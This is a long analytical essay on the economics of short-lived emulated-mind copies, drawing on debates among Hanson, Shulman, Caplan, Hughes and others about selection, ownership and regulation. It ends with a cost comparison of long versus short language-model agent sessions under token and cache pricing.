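The number of rounds depends more on the size of the advantage than on how rare willing minds are at the start. Making those minds a thousand times rarer only doubles the number of rounds, while cutting the advantage from 100% to 10% multiplies it by about seven.

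How long this takes depends on how quickly a lineage can turn revenue into more hardware. If a round takes a week, a lineage with a 10% advantage grows from a 0.1% share to a majority in about 17 months. If a round takes a month, the same growth takes six years. That may be too long, because in the talk Hanson expects the em economy to double every month for only a year or two before something else replaces it. After 24 monthly rounds, the lineage's share would be about 1%.

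The formula also assumes that copies inherit the template's attitude, that customers treat the two kinds of work as equal, that no law restricts the willing lineage and that its advantage stays constant. The last assumption is the weakest, because lineages that insist on lasting could respond to competition by resting less. If they went from twelve hours of work a day to sixteen, the willing lineage's advantage would fall from a factor of 2 to 1.5, and it would need 18 rounds instead of ten to reach a majority. The willing lineage has no advantage in trades where a worker's own memories are worth more than the saving on rest. It could therefore take over bookkeeping and still have few customers among family businesses that want the same lawyer every year.

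However, investors don't have to wait for slow compounding. Hanson expected them to seek out the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. An investor who already knows which bookkeeper is willing can pay for a million copies in the first round. The rounds in the table apply to a market where investors discover willing minds only through their profits.

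### Devotion or a contract

In a superorganism, each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the lineage's shared aims. Shulman argued that superorganisms' productivity could easily lead to them "overwhelmingly dominating an unregulated market" and making up most of the emulation population.

Shulman's mechanism is a bidding war for hardware. Suppose an hour of work sells for $1. A lineage whose copies work every hour they run can pay up to $1 for an hour of hardware, while a lineage whose copies rest half the time can pay at most 50 cents. If the first lineage bids 60 cents, the second can no longer afford to run. He thought that in a market this competitive, even a modest advantage could price self-concerned emulations out of existence.

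He also thought that shared aims could partly replace courts. Members who all want their lineage to recover its training costs would limit their own copying without a patent or contract.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of these gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and more efficient farmers have displaced others, without any devotion to a common cause. He accepted that agreeing on the terms of a copy's life in advance would select for people who peacefully accept such deals, but thought this would take much less selection than producing devotion to a superorganism.

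He also doubted that shared values were easy to achieve. Evolution and culture have long pushed people towards loyalty to small teams, and he suspected that pushing minds further in that direction would weaken other traits, such as mental agility. Organisms and firms achieve a lot of loyalty on a small scale, but nations achieve much less. He conceded that workers in a trade will find it somewhat easier to cooperate if training makes it efficient for them all to be copies of the same em, but he saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

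A commenter on the post added that sharing values isn't enough, because a million copies who all believe that the individual comes first will each refuse to end. Shulman's argument requires copies who all put the group's needs ahead of their own lives.

Hanson's version requires less of a worker, because a copy can wish it had another day and still keep to its contract. More people would probably keep such an agreement than would die for their lineage, so a larger share of minds would be willing. But someone would have to enforce the agreement when a copy changed its mind, which wouldn't be necessary with Shulman's devoted copies. The forecast that most workers will be short-lived requires only the weaker kind of acceptance.

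### Why a copy might not mind

Shulman wrote that the basis for a copy's willingness "is not essential", because many combinations of values and beliefs would produce the same behaviour. The first of his three examples was the views of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is a relation between mental states, not whether someone is strictly the same person. This relation, which Parfit called Relation R, consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and overlapping chains of such connections across a life.

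When a copy splits from its template at nine o'clock and ends at ten, other copies share all its memories except those of the last hour. If what matters is that someone with nearly the same memories and character still exists, the copy loses very little.

But Relation R can also be read as running forward in time, from a person to someone whose later memories and plans grow out of theirs. On that reading, a follower of Parfit could accept being rebuilt elsewhere by a machine and still object to being a copy that ends at ten, because nobody's memories grow out of that copy's last hour. Leaving notes for the other copies would pass on only a little of the hour.

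Shulman's second example is loyalty to a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. The third example is consequentialism, the view that people should judge actions by their results. A consequentialist might approve of replacing one emulation with another that will do more good.

The soldier and the consequentialist can both believe that ending a copy is death and still accept it, but only if they think the work is worth dying for. Few people would think that of routine work such as matching invoices to orders. For such work, a market would more often have to rely on people who think little is lost when a copy ends, or who are loyal to their lineage of copies.

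Shulman noted that even an emulation that cares only about its own future has a reason to encourage loyalty among its future copies. Suppose A is about to split into B and C and cares about both equally. If there is hardware for only one of them and C has the better-paid job, A would want B to give way. B will do so willingly only if it cares about C as much as about itself. A therefore gains by arranging for its descendants to value each other, though it may not value copies that split off in the past.

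### What philosophers think about survival

Surveys by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, give some evidence of how common these views are. In 2009, PhilPapers asked philosophers about a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere from new matter. Of 931 respondents, 36% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies. *Who Are You?*, a blog post about the results, notes that the whole question was "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?", so respondents had to supply the details themselves.

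According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 35% of those who answered in 2020 chose survival and 40% chose death. These figures leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue, but the 2009 figures include them. Including them in 2020 lowers the shares to 31% and 35%. PhilPapers also surveyed a broader group in 2020 and warns against comparing the two sets of results, so the change since 2009 doesn't show that philosophers have become more doubtful.

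In the 2020 survey, 27% of respondents thought a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, and 54% thought the person would die.

These questions are only loosely related to short-lived copies, because both are about someone who has a successor with all of their memories. As Shulman acknowledged, the teletransporter question covers an individual's "descendants" but not "copy-siblings" who share an ancestor. A bookkeeper copy that ends after an hour has siblings but no descendants. Someone who answered "survival" to both questions could still refuse to be that copy, and a soldier or consequentialist could agree to be it despite answering "death" to both.

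If other people's views resemble those of philosophers, the survey makes it unlikely that willing people are too rare to find. Even if only one in a hundred of those who think they would survive emulation would also accept ending as a short-lived copy, about one person in 360 would be willing. That is nearly three times the starting share in the one-in-1,000 example.

### Would the market pick the most compliant?

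If employers choose whom to copy, they may look for docility as well as a relaxed attitude to ending. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), a colleague of Hanson's, expects most ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He thinks the people who control copying at the start will choose docile minds and keep breeding for docility, as farmers do with animals. He considers the motive simple, since the owner of a docile worker needn't spend anything to force it to comply.

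Much of Hanson's *The Age of Em* reasons that copies will behave as people usually do in the same situation. In his review, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan objects that only a tiny, hand-picked group of people will ever have copies. He argues that if these are the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, most of the book's detail is close to the opposite of what would happen. He calls it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religion.

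In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson accepted that ems might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but argued that they would still be recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by comparing them with modern people. Today's workers also accept more explicit ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have.

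The economists Hanson and Caplan agree that competition will favour the minds that produce the most per subjective minute, but they disagree about which minds those are. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and had never come across one that said robot-like workers did best in modern jobs. He asked Caplan for citations or even examples.

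At Hanson's request, Caplan also checked five random pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and judged the book 80% wrong. Hanson counted 12 disagreements in the 19 verdicts he considered usable, or 63%. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like, and without those the figure would be 31%. The audit shows how much of the book depends on whether ems would be robot-like, but it doesn't help answer that question because both men were judging their own dispute.

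Caplan replied that research on motivating workers covers people who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they produced a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. But the fear of death would do little to motivate a worker selected for not minding its own end. An employer who wants copies that are both short-lived and frightened would have to threaten them with something else, such as pain, or choose a different kind of mind.

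In his review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander expected competition to strip away far more of human nature than Hanson did, until ems thought only about the task in front of them. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that many apparent distractions are useful. Workers who take breaks produce more, apparently regardless of their motivation. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who cultivate colleagues often do better than those who focus only on the task, and love and sex help to build such relationships.

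This defence is more convincing for long-lived workers than for short-lived ones. A copy that ends before its first break doesn't benefit from breaks, and one that works alone for an hour has little use for friends. But its template may still need breaks and friends to become and remain a good worker. If so, a market in short-lived copies would select templates that lead full lives and, like Hanson's plumber, are content for most of their copies to do nothing but work.

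Both sides of the dispute predict that copies will accept being ended, and compliant minds would make short-lived copies easier to use. Compliance would also weaken some of Hanson's other predictions. For example, he expects employers to copy whole teams because people resent colleagues who forget what they were told, but a sufficiently docile worker might repeat the explanation every day without resentment.

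### Selection for values nobody wants

Selection that spreads a calm attitude to being ended could go on to change other traits. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. Bostrom argues that in some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits succeed. Shulman, who cites this paper, describes the danger as the loss of happiness, conscious experience and humour.

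Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* returns to the problem in a chapter on multipolar outcomes, where many powerful agents compete and none is in charge. Investors would profit by copying workers content to work for subsistence pay. At the extreme, he imagines a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody left to benefit, which he compares to a Disneyland without children.

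How much of human life selection would remove depends on how much of it makes workers more productive. Hanson's 1994 essay predicted the loss of "frills" that add nothing to long-term productivity. Competition would preserve friendship and curiosity if they make workers better at their jobs. If they don't, a lineage without them would need only a 3% advantage per round to grow from one in 1,000 to a majority in 234 rounds. Neither the literature on productive workers that Hanson uses nor Bostrom's scenarios can show which is true for minds that live for an hour, because no such worker has existed.

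### When the hour is up

A mind that agrees to be copied for an hour at a time may feel differently as a copy whose hour is ending, because when it agreed it was imagining the end of some other copy. In his talk, Hanson suggests that a short-lived copy might decide that it is a new creature with a short life and say "I hate this".

An employer can't rely on the template's memories for reassurance about how its copies will react to being stopped. Hanson's plumber remembers twenty years of two-hour days, but always as the copy who went on to the next day. He has no memory of being one of the 999 copies who stopped each day.

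An employer can get better evidence by watching what copies do. If 1,000 copies of the same template finish an hour's work and none objects to ending, the true refusal rate is probably below 0.3%. That estimate applies only to copies of that template doing similar jobs. A copy might be less willing to end after an hour counselling a frightened child than after an hour checking invoices, and it has more to lose after twelve hours than after one.

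Even rare refusals can be expensive. Suppose a one-hour copy saves its employer $1 compared with a lasting worker, and each refusal costs $100 in delay, argument and storage. The saving disappears if one copy in 100 refuses. A copy that works for twelve hours saves $12, so the employer breaks even if 12 in 100 refuse. If copies object more as they accumulate memories, additional refusals will offset part of that larger saving.

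If employers bear these costs, the market selects templates by how their copies behave at the end rather than by what the templates promise. A lineage whose copies often refuse becomes more expensive to hire and grows more slowly. But copies of one person may not behave alike. In 1994 Hanson suggested that an upload in a family of a million would try especially hard to be different, including in its values. He compared this with identical twins, who he said differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. Short-lived copies have little time to develop such differences, but a template competing with others from its lineage might develop them.

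### Finding willing people who are also good

People willing to be copied and discarded may also be worse workers. Someone who doesn't mind losing an afternoon's memories might take less care over that afternoon's work, or have less ambition to learn the trade. But by the earlier productivity test, a copy that costs almost nothing to start can compete with a lasting worker on twelve-hour days if it produces more than half as much per hour. To compete with one on sixteen-hour days, it has to produce more than two-thirds as much.

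A shortage of talent among willing people would probably not close a gap that wide. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the few hundred most productive people. If one person in 1,000 is willing, and willingness is unrelated to ability, probably none of the top 300 would be willing, and an employer would have to search roughly the best 1,000 to find someone who is. If ability is normally distributed among ten billion people, the best person is about 6.4 standard deviations above average and the thousandth best about 5.2. If each standard deviation adds 20% of average output, the thousandth best produces about 10% less than the best.

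Even if only one person in a million is willing to be copied, the best of them would probably rank around millionth in the world and produce about a quarter less than the top person. That person would not need to know the trade already, since Hanson expected investors to pay for copies to learn new trades whenever wages made it worthwhile. He thought that if scanning stayed expensive, copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs.

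The first few dozen people scanned will not be a random sample. Hanson notes in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the original brain. Volunteers would therefore tend to believe that an emulation of them is still them, which is a start towards accepting a copy's end. Random scans could easily miss people willing to accept that. If one person in 1,000 is willing, 100 random scans have less than a one in ten chance of including such a person, while 1,000 scans have a 63% chance.

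Many of the first people to be scanned might volunteer because they badly want to go on living. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that many early uploads could be cryonics patients, people frozen in the hope that later technology would revive them. If one person in 1,000 would agree to be ended after a day's work, the chance of finding at least one such person in the first 1,000 scans is 63%. If these volunteers are only a tenth as likely to agree, the chance falls to about 10%. The earliest copyable workers could then be the least willing to be ended, and employers would have to wait for a wider range of people to volunteer.

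## How ownership and law change the incentive

Ownership determines who gets the money saved by replacing a lasting digital worker with fresh copies, and law can reduce that saving. At $1 an hour for hardware and a rest ratio of 1, the saving is $12 on every twelve-hour day. A digital bookkeeper may refuse to end when its hour is up, but its refusal matters only if somebody has to respect it. Otherwise, whoever controls the computer can switch it off, or whoever pays for the hardware can stop paying.

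### Who ends the copy and who keeps the saving

An employer that owns the copy decides when it ends. The employer pays for every hour the copy runs and keeps everything the copy earns, so it gains the full $12 by ending the copy in the evening and starting a rested one in the morning. The copy loses whatever the rest of its life would have been worth to it, but that loss doesn't appear in the employer's accounts.

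A free copy can decide whether to keep running only while it can pay for its hardware. Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour and customers pay $1.50 an hour for bookkeeping. A copy that works twelve hours earns $18, spends $12 on hardware, and has $6 left, enough to run for six more hours. A night's rest takes twelve, so a copy without savings runs out of money before morning. It can be shut down this way without anyone ordering it, and the customer who got cheap bookkeeping may never find out.

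Whether a lender wants an indebted copy to keep running depends on what the loan paid for. A lender that financed the hardware can rent it to someone else as soon as the copy stops. But suppose the loan paid for $600 of training, which the copy repays at 50 cents per hour of work. After twelve hours the copy has repaid $6, and the lender wants it to work for another 1,188 hours. Hanson suggested in a 1994 essay that investors might lend to a whole family of copies instead. A thousand copies could repay the $600 in twelve hours at 5 cents an hour each, and the lender would then have no reason to care how long any of them lasted.

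A lineage that owns its members and sells their labour keeps the $12, as an employer would. Its members can agree to the arrangement before they split, but one copy may still make the decision while another bears the loss. If lasting members run the lineage, they collect the saving every day and never end themselves. The lineage does bear some costs that an outside employer might escape. Hanson expects lineages to be units of liability as well as finance, so a lineage would remain liable for a copy's mistakes after that copy had ended.

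In a comment on Overcoming Bias, Hanson said his best guess was that ems would be "free though perhaps indebted", but that theory doesn't support a strong prediction.

### Whether owning ems would pay

In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that em slavery is possible but that low wages remove most of the profit from it. An owner gains only the difference between what a worker earns and the cost of keeping that worker. Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes the economist Paul Krugman on a historical parallel with serfdom, which had withered away in crowded Europe by 1300, when a free worker cost little more than his keep. Russian landowners imposed serfdom in the 16th century, after new land opened up and labour became scarce.

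Owning a worker also has costs. Suppose that guarding an unwilling worker and the work it does badly together cost the owner a tenth of the worker's output. The owner then gains or loses the following amounts compared with hiring a free worker at the market price.

| Price of an hour's work | Surplus over $1 of hardware | Owner's gain after control costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1.01 | 1 cent | Loss of 9 cents |
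| $1.50 | 50 cents | 35 cents |
| $4.00 | $3.00 | $2.60 |

Owning the worker pays only if the price is above about $1.11. Hanson's claim is therefore right for wages 1% above hardware cost, but his forecast allows wages of up to about four times that cost. The owner would have to use some of the surplus to cover training costs, but could still make a good profit near the top of that range.

The need for rest weakens the claim further. Suppose that all free workers refuse to be ended. Each needs $2 of hardware for every hour of work, including the hardware used during rest, so a wage of $2 an hour provides only subsistence. An owner who can end copies without their consent pays $1 for the same hour of work and sells it for just under $2. The owner therefore makes a profit of nearly 100% before control costs, even though free workers earn only subsistence. This profit disappears only when enough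 free lineages accept being ended to push the price down towards $1. Ownership is therefore most profitable when few minds are willing to be ended, as might be the case among the first people scanned.

Caplan thinks owners could control ems cheaply. He expects most people not to see ems as human, and therefore expects the law not to treat them as human. An owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to find out what they can do, then threaten every other copy with pain if it did less. A reader, Peter McCluskey, replied that this works only if tasks are fairly uniform and stay that way. A human owner who checked once a day would leave a typical em unsupervised for three or four of its own years. Em managers would have to supervise instead, and he expected them to show the workers empathy for the same reasons that human managers do. But short-lived copies can do very uniform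 work, such as an hour of matching invoices, so Caplan's argument is stronger for them than for most other ems.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed the historical literature and concluded that owners used pain and close control mainly for simple work, such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. They more often let slaves keep some of their earnings when a job needed judgement. Since he expects most em jobs to be complex, he thinks that "debt should be good enough". *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen 2016) objected that the review was too quick and that some of its historical statements were wrong. Hanson's argument is also in tension with his forecast of hour-long tasks, because dividing a complex job into short pieces could make many of them simple enough to supervise by force.

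### A charge on each copy

A government that dislikes short-lived copies could put a price on them. If it charges F for each new copy,

cost of a short-lived copy per hour of work = c + (k + F)/h

This is the earlier cost formula with the charge added to the startup cost. A lasting worker incurs the charge once, so it is spread over a whole career. With startup costs close to zero, a lasting worker costs $2 per hour of work, and short-lived copies cost the following.

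| Charge per copy | One-hour copy, per hour | Twelve-hour copy, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $1 | $2.00 | $1.08 |
| $6 | $7.00 | $1.50 |
| $12 | $13.00 | $2.00 |

A charge of $1 per copy, the price of one hour of hardware, removes the whole saving on one-hour copies but only a twelfth of the saving on twelve-hour copies. Employers would respond by making fewer copies and working each one longer.

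A much smaller charge per copy might be enough to shift work from one-hour copies to twelve-hour copies. Apart from freshness, a one-hour copy's only advantage is that it never takes a break. If running a copy costs $1 an hour and breaks take up a tenth of a twelve-hour copy's day, each hour of its work costs $1.11 before any charge. A charge of about 12 cents per copy makes the two equally expensive. Hanson's prediction that many tasks will go to hour-long copies is therefore far more sensitive to law than his prediction that workers will last only a day.

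Copies' lives would lengthen to one working day, and one-day copies would remain the cheapest option at any charge below $12. A copy that works for two days has to rest during the night in between, so its employer avoids only one night's rest out of two. Above $12, keeping the worker is cheaper.

Hanson advised politicians in 1994 to tax uploads and copies instead of forbidding them, and to give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. A tax per copy could raise less than they expected, because employers could run each copy for longer. At $1 per copy, twelve million hours of work would raise $12 million if employers used one-hour copies, but only $1 million if they switched to twelve-hour copies. Taxing each hour of running would strengthen the incentive to end copies, because the tax would also apply to the hours lasting workers spent asleep. A tax of $1 an hour would raise the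 cost of an hour's work from $1 to $2 for a fresh copy and from $2 to $4 for a lasting worker.

### Storage duties and minimum running times

A duty to store finished copies adds the cost of storage to each copy. At the earlier example's price for storing a full copy, a one-hour copy loses its advantage after 16 hours of storage and a twelve-hour copy after eight days. Keeping a full copy for five years would cost $2,750, so a duty to do so would end the use of such short-lived copies.

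The effect of a storage requirement depends as much on what counts as a stored copy as on how long it must be kept. If the law accepted the template and a recording of the copy's work, five years of storage would cost about $3 for a one-hour copy and $6 for a twelve-hour copy. One-hour copies would no longer be profitable, while twelve-hour copies would keep half their advantage. On Hanson's middle estimate of storage costs, even a duty to keep full copies would cost almost nothing and change nobody's behaviour.

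A required minimum running time affects only copies that would otherwise have ended sooner. If every copy must run for at least L hours and works for h of them,

cost of a short-lived copy per hour of work = cL/h

when L is longer than h. A two-hour minimum doubles the cost of a one-hour copy that spends its second hour idle, which removes the saving, but leaves twelve-hour copies alone. A 24-hour minimum removes the saving on those as well. With a 30-day minimum, an employer would probably let each copy work and rest for the whole month, at the same $2 an hour as a lasting worker. It could still end the copy on the last day, but would gain nothing by doing so.

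Such a law would have to count hours as the copy experiences them. If the law set a 24-hour minimum in clock time, an operator could slow a finished copy to a thousandth of human speed and comply for about 2 cents of computing. An em kept running at a thousand times human speed would experience the same 24 hours as 2.7 years. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that requiring human speed could multiply the cost of an em designed to run a thousand times slower.

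Another commenter there defended such rights by arguing that ems could waive them. Waivers would make the law ineffective for short-lived copies, because selection would favour lineages that waived the minimum.

### The Hanson-Hughes debate

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes argued about whether a forecast like this can leave politics out. Hughes had called the scenario in Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied that he had been forecasting, not recommending, and that economists usually analyse a lightly regulated case first and then vary it. Hughes remained sceptical because the essay had dismissed so many ways democratic governments might change the outcome.

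Hughes wanted limits on copying, a basic income and, if growth became very fast, regulation to slow the transition. He pointed out that when governments sent children to school instead of letting them work in fields and factories, parents had less economic reason to have children. By the same logic, laws that made copies less profitable would lead to fewer copies.

He also proposed laws on working time, including a limit of 50 hours a week, which would affect short-lived copies in ways he didn't discuss. A one-hour copy would never reach that limit. A lasting worker who did would have 118 hours off each week, a rest ratio of 2.36, so an hour of its work would cost $3.36. Using a fresh copy would then save $2.36 an hour instead of $1, so a law meant to protect workers would increase the incentive to end them.

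Hughes's other rule would reserve at least 30% of an upload's computing time for its own enrichment. A one-hour copy would get 26 minutes to itself and a twelve-hour copy about five hours, so both would cost $1.43 per hour of work. A lasting worker would still cost $2 per hour of work if its rest counts towards the 30%. The rule would therefore cut the saving from using short-lived copies by 43%, but it would give employers no reason to lengthen a copy's life.

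Hanson kept asking who would count as poor under redistribution. If a lineage has a million members who own $10 each, every member is poor but the lineage has $10 million. Hughes answered that money should go from rich to poor "regardless of their number or instantiation". He later accepted that counting copies was a serious problem, and suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people because they diverge quickly, though a copy that lives for an hour has little time to diverge. A basic income paid to every copy would also need a limit on copying, because if it exceeded the cost of hardware, a lineage could profit by making copies that did no work.

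Hughes and Hanson also disagreed about that limit. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so preventing copies wrongs nobody. Hanson thought it good to create lives worth living, which he saw as a reason, though not a decisive one, against policies that would prevent vast numbers of them. This objection is weaker against a small per-copy charge, because an employer who replaces twelve one-hour copies with one twelve-hour copy reduces the number of lives but not the total hours lived.

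The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate, thought Hughes had rushed to prescribe remedies, but agreed that the owners of the computers might want to intervene, perhaps by taxing rapid copying. He would consider rights for simulated people only after their work had met the needs of the physical world. Giulio Prisco, who also commented, expected people to enslave uploads wherever they could do so without consequences. He wanted laws backed by technology like the software that restricts copying of films and music, but expected crackers to get around it. He also doubted that humans and uploads would remain separate groups. If they did not, it would be harder to redistribute from one to the other.

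### Hidden copies

Hanson gave Hughes an example of how tempting it would be to evade wage law. Suppose hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. An upload called John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year. Using copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to complain. To catch him, inspectors might have to examine every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or know how many workers each product requires. Hanson therefore found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. High legal wages could also tempt criminals to copy ems against their will, according to Overcoming Bias.

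Firms would gain much less from breaking rules on short-lived copies. A complete ban would raise the cost of an hour's work from $1 to $2 or $3, well below Hanson's tenfold limit. With a $1 charge per copy, an honest employer could use twelve-hour copies at $1.08 an hour, so a rival who hid one-hour copies would save only 8 cents an hour. That might not cover the cost of hiding a data centre. But cheating could also be easier, because the firm could run its computers openly and hide only how often it restarted the workers. Inspectors would need reliable records of when each copy began and ended.

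Hughes thought that better technology would make enforcement cheaper. For example, he broke the speed limit every day but had received only two tickets in ten years, whereas trackers in cars could detect every offence. Voters could then decide whether they wanted the law enforced.

Shulman suggested that emulations could do the policing. A government could make one copy of a trusted officer for each resident and regularly replace the copies with fresh ones. States that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams and restore the inspectors to earlier saved states, so that they kept no memory of another country's secrets. A government that used this method to enforce limits on short-lived copies would have to exempt its own police, since they would be short-lived copies too.

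### Competition between countries

A firm that can't hide its copies may be able to run them abroad instead. Hanson told Hughes that wage rules would require global governance to prevent "free wage zones", and Hughes agreed. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson likewise concludes that limits on copying need strong global coordination and surveillance, which are hard to manage.

Shulman argued that countries would also compete for power. If economies double every few weeks, a state that permits self-sacrificing copies could soon have most of the world's economic and military strength. Unless some form of global governance could control this competition, other states might abandon their rules to keep up, or the permissive state might impose its values on them. Hanson similarly told io9 that the em economy would flourish in the few places that quickly allowed em-friendly practices, and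 that these places would soon dominate the world.

The argument depends heavily on the speed of growth. Suppose two countries start equal, but the permissive one doubles its economy every four weeks and the other every five. The permissive economy is twice as large after 20 weeks and six times as large after a year. If the doubling times were 15 years and 18.75 years, it would take 75 years to become twice as large, which would leave time to negotiate a treaty. The argument also depends on how much output the rule loses. A 12-cent charge that turns one-hour copies into twelve-hour copies reduces output per hour of hardware by about a tenth, while a ban reduces it by at least half. Countries could therefore keep a small charge much longer than a ban.

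### Current law

Existing law treats AI systems as property or services, not as workers who could own themselves. Idaho and Utah deny AI legal personhood by statute, and Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would do the same and declare AI systems nonsentient. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a machine can't be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because copyright law assumes that an author can own property. A worker that can't own property can't save its wages or borrow against them, so a language-model agent can't be a free but indebted copy.

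Some rules require operators to keep records. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty for providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. That obligation ended in September 2025. These duties are like a requirement to store a recording, which is cheap to meet. They don't set a minimum running time for an instance (one running session of a model) or charge anyone for ending it.

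## What it costs to start, continue and end a language-model agent

An operator ends a language-model agent by no longer sending it text, and a replacement starts within seconds. If cheap copying leads employers to use short-lived workers, this should already be visible in how they use these agents. The agents' prices and test scores show what buyers get for their money, but not whether an agent is a mind or whether it is harmed when it is ended.

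### How an instance works

A language model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay fixed while the model works. An operator starts an instance by sending the model a text, called the context, that contains its instructions, a description of the tools it may use and the task. The model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. The operator's software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. Each round is a call, and the calls continue until the instance finishes the task or the software stops it.

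All instances of a model start from the same weights, just as the copies in Hanson's example all start from the same rested plumber in the morning. An agent on its fiftieth call differs from a new one only in that its input includes the text from the previous 49 calls. Nothing from that text carries over to the next instance unless someone saves it in a summary or a file.

An instance can also start other instances. Suppose an agent has to compare the accounts of five companies. It can give a short briefing on each company to a separate subagent, which reads the accounts in its own context and sends back a page of findings. The lead agent then reads five pages instead of five sets of accounts. Unlike an em's copies, the subagents can run on a cheaper model than the lead agent does.

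Starting an instance costs very little. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words. Anthropic's price list, *Pricing*, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens. Instructions for using tools, running commands and editing text take up 1,585 tokens, which cost about 0.6 cents. A 5,000-token briefing adds 2 cents.

### Why long sessions cost more

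Unlike emulations, language models do not tire, so their rest ratio r is zero. Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour to host a running session and nothing while it waits for a reply. Under the earlier productivity test, an operator should therefore keep any worker whose memories make it even slightly more productive.

That test left out any extra cost of remembering. An em's brain costs the same to run whether it remembers a day or a decade. But a language-model agent must reread its memories at every call, so its bill grows with the square of the session's length, as Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*.

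If each call adds a tokens to the context, a session of n calls reads

a × n(n + 1)/2 tokens

If each call adds 2,000 tokens to the context, the model takes in 2,000 tokens on the first call and 200,000 on the hundredth. A session of 100 calls uses 10.1 million input tokens.

The same work could instead be split into ten sessions of ten calls, with each session also reading a 5,000-token briefing at every call. Each session would read 110,000 tokens of its own work and 50,000 of briefing. All ten would read 1.6 million tokens, less than a sixth as much as the single long session. At $8 per million input tokens, the price for both Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the input cost falls from $80.80 to $12.80.

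### What cached input does to the saving

Few operators pay that much, because consecutive calls begin with the same text, and a provider can cache the results of processing it and reuse them at the next call. With Fable 5.2, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, and reading it back costs 20 cents, a fortieth of the ordinary input price. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives $10 for storing text for 30 minutes with GPT-6.2 Astra and 40 cents for reading it.

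The long session stores 200,000 tokens and reads 9.9 million from the cache. The ten short sessions store 250,000, because each has its own briefing, and read 1.35 million. If the agents have to brief each other, they also write nine handovers, at $40 per million output tokens on the two larger models. The table leaves out the cost of the agents' other output, which is the same either way.

| Prices used | One session of 100 calls | Ten sessions of ten calls | Ten sessions, including handovers |
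|---|---|---|---|
| $8 per million tokens, no cache | $80.80 | $12.80 | $14.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with cache | $5.96 | $3.04 | $4.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 with cache | $3.98 | $2.77 | $4.57 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with cache | $0.47 | $0.04 | $0.07 |

Caching reduces the cost of the long session on Fable 5.2 from six times that of short sessions to 1.4 times. Once the agents write their own handovers, the long session is cheaper. Haiku 5.5 is different because Anthropic charges five times as much for every token in a request longer than 100,000 tokens, and requests in the second half of the long session exceed that length.

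Ten calls is also not the best length for a session. If w is the price of storing a token in the cache, q the price of reading it back, p the price of output and b the length of the briefing, the cheapest number of calls per session is

n = √(2b(w + p − q) ÷ (aq))

A longer briefing favours longer sessions, while a higher reading price favours shorter ones. With the same 2,000 tokens per call and 5,000-token briefing, the cheapest session lasts five calls without a cache and about 18 if cached text costs a tenth of the input price, as it still does on most of Anthropic's older models. It lasts 25 calls for GPT-6.2 Astra and 35 for Fable 5.2. Hanson's saving on sleep would last as long as minds need sleep, but this one depends on providers' prices, and recent price cuts have favoured longer sessions.

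At the same prices, an agent's memory is worth keeping only if it raises output enough to cover its cost. Suppose each call on Fable 5.2 adds 2,000 tokens of new text and 500 tokens of output, for a total of 4 cents. Carrying 100,000 tokens of history adds 2 cents, so the agent must be 50% more productive per call to justify keeping it. Without a cache, the history would add 80 cents, and the agent would have to produce about 23 times as much per call as one with no history.

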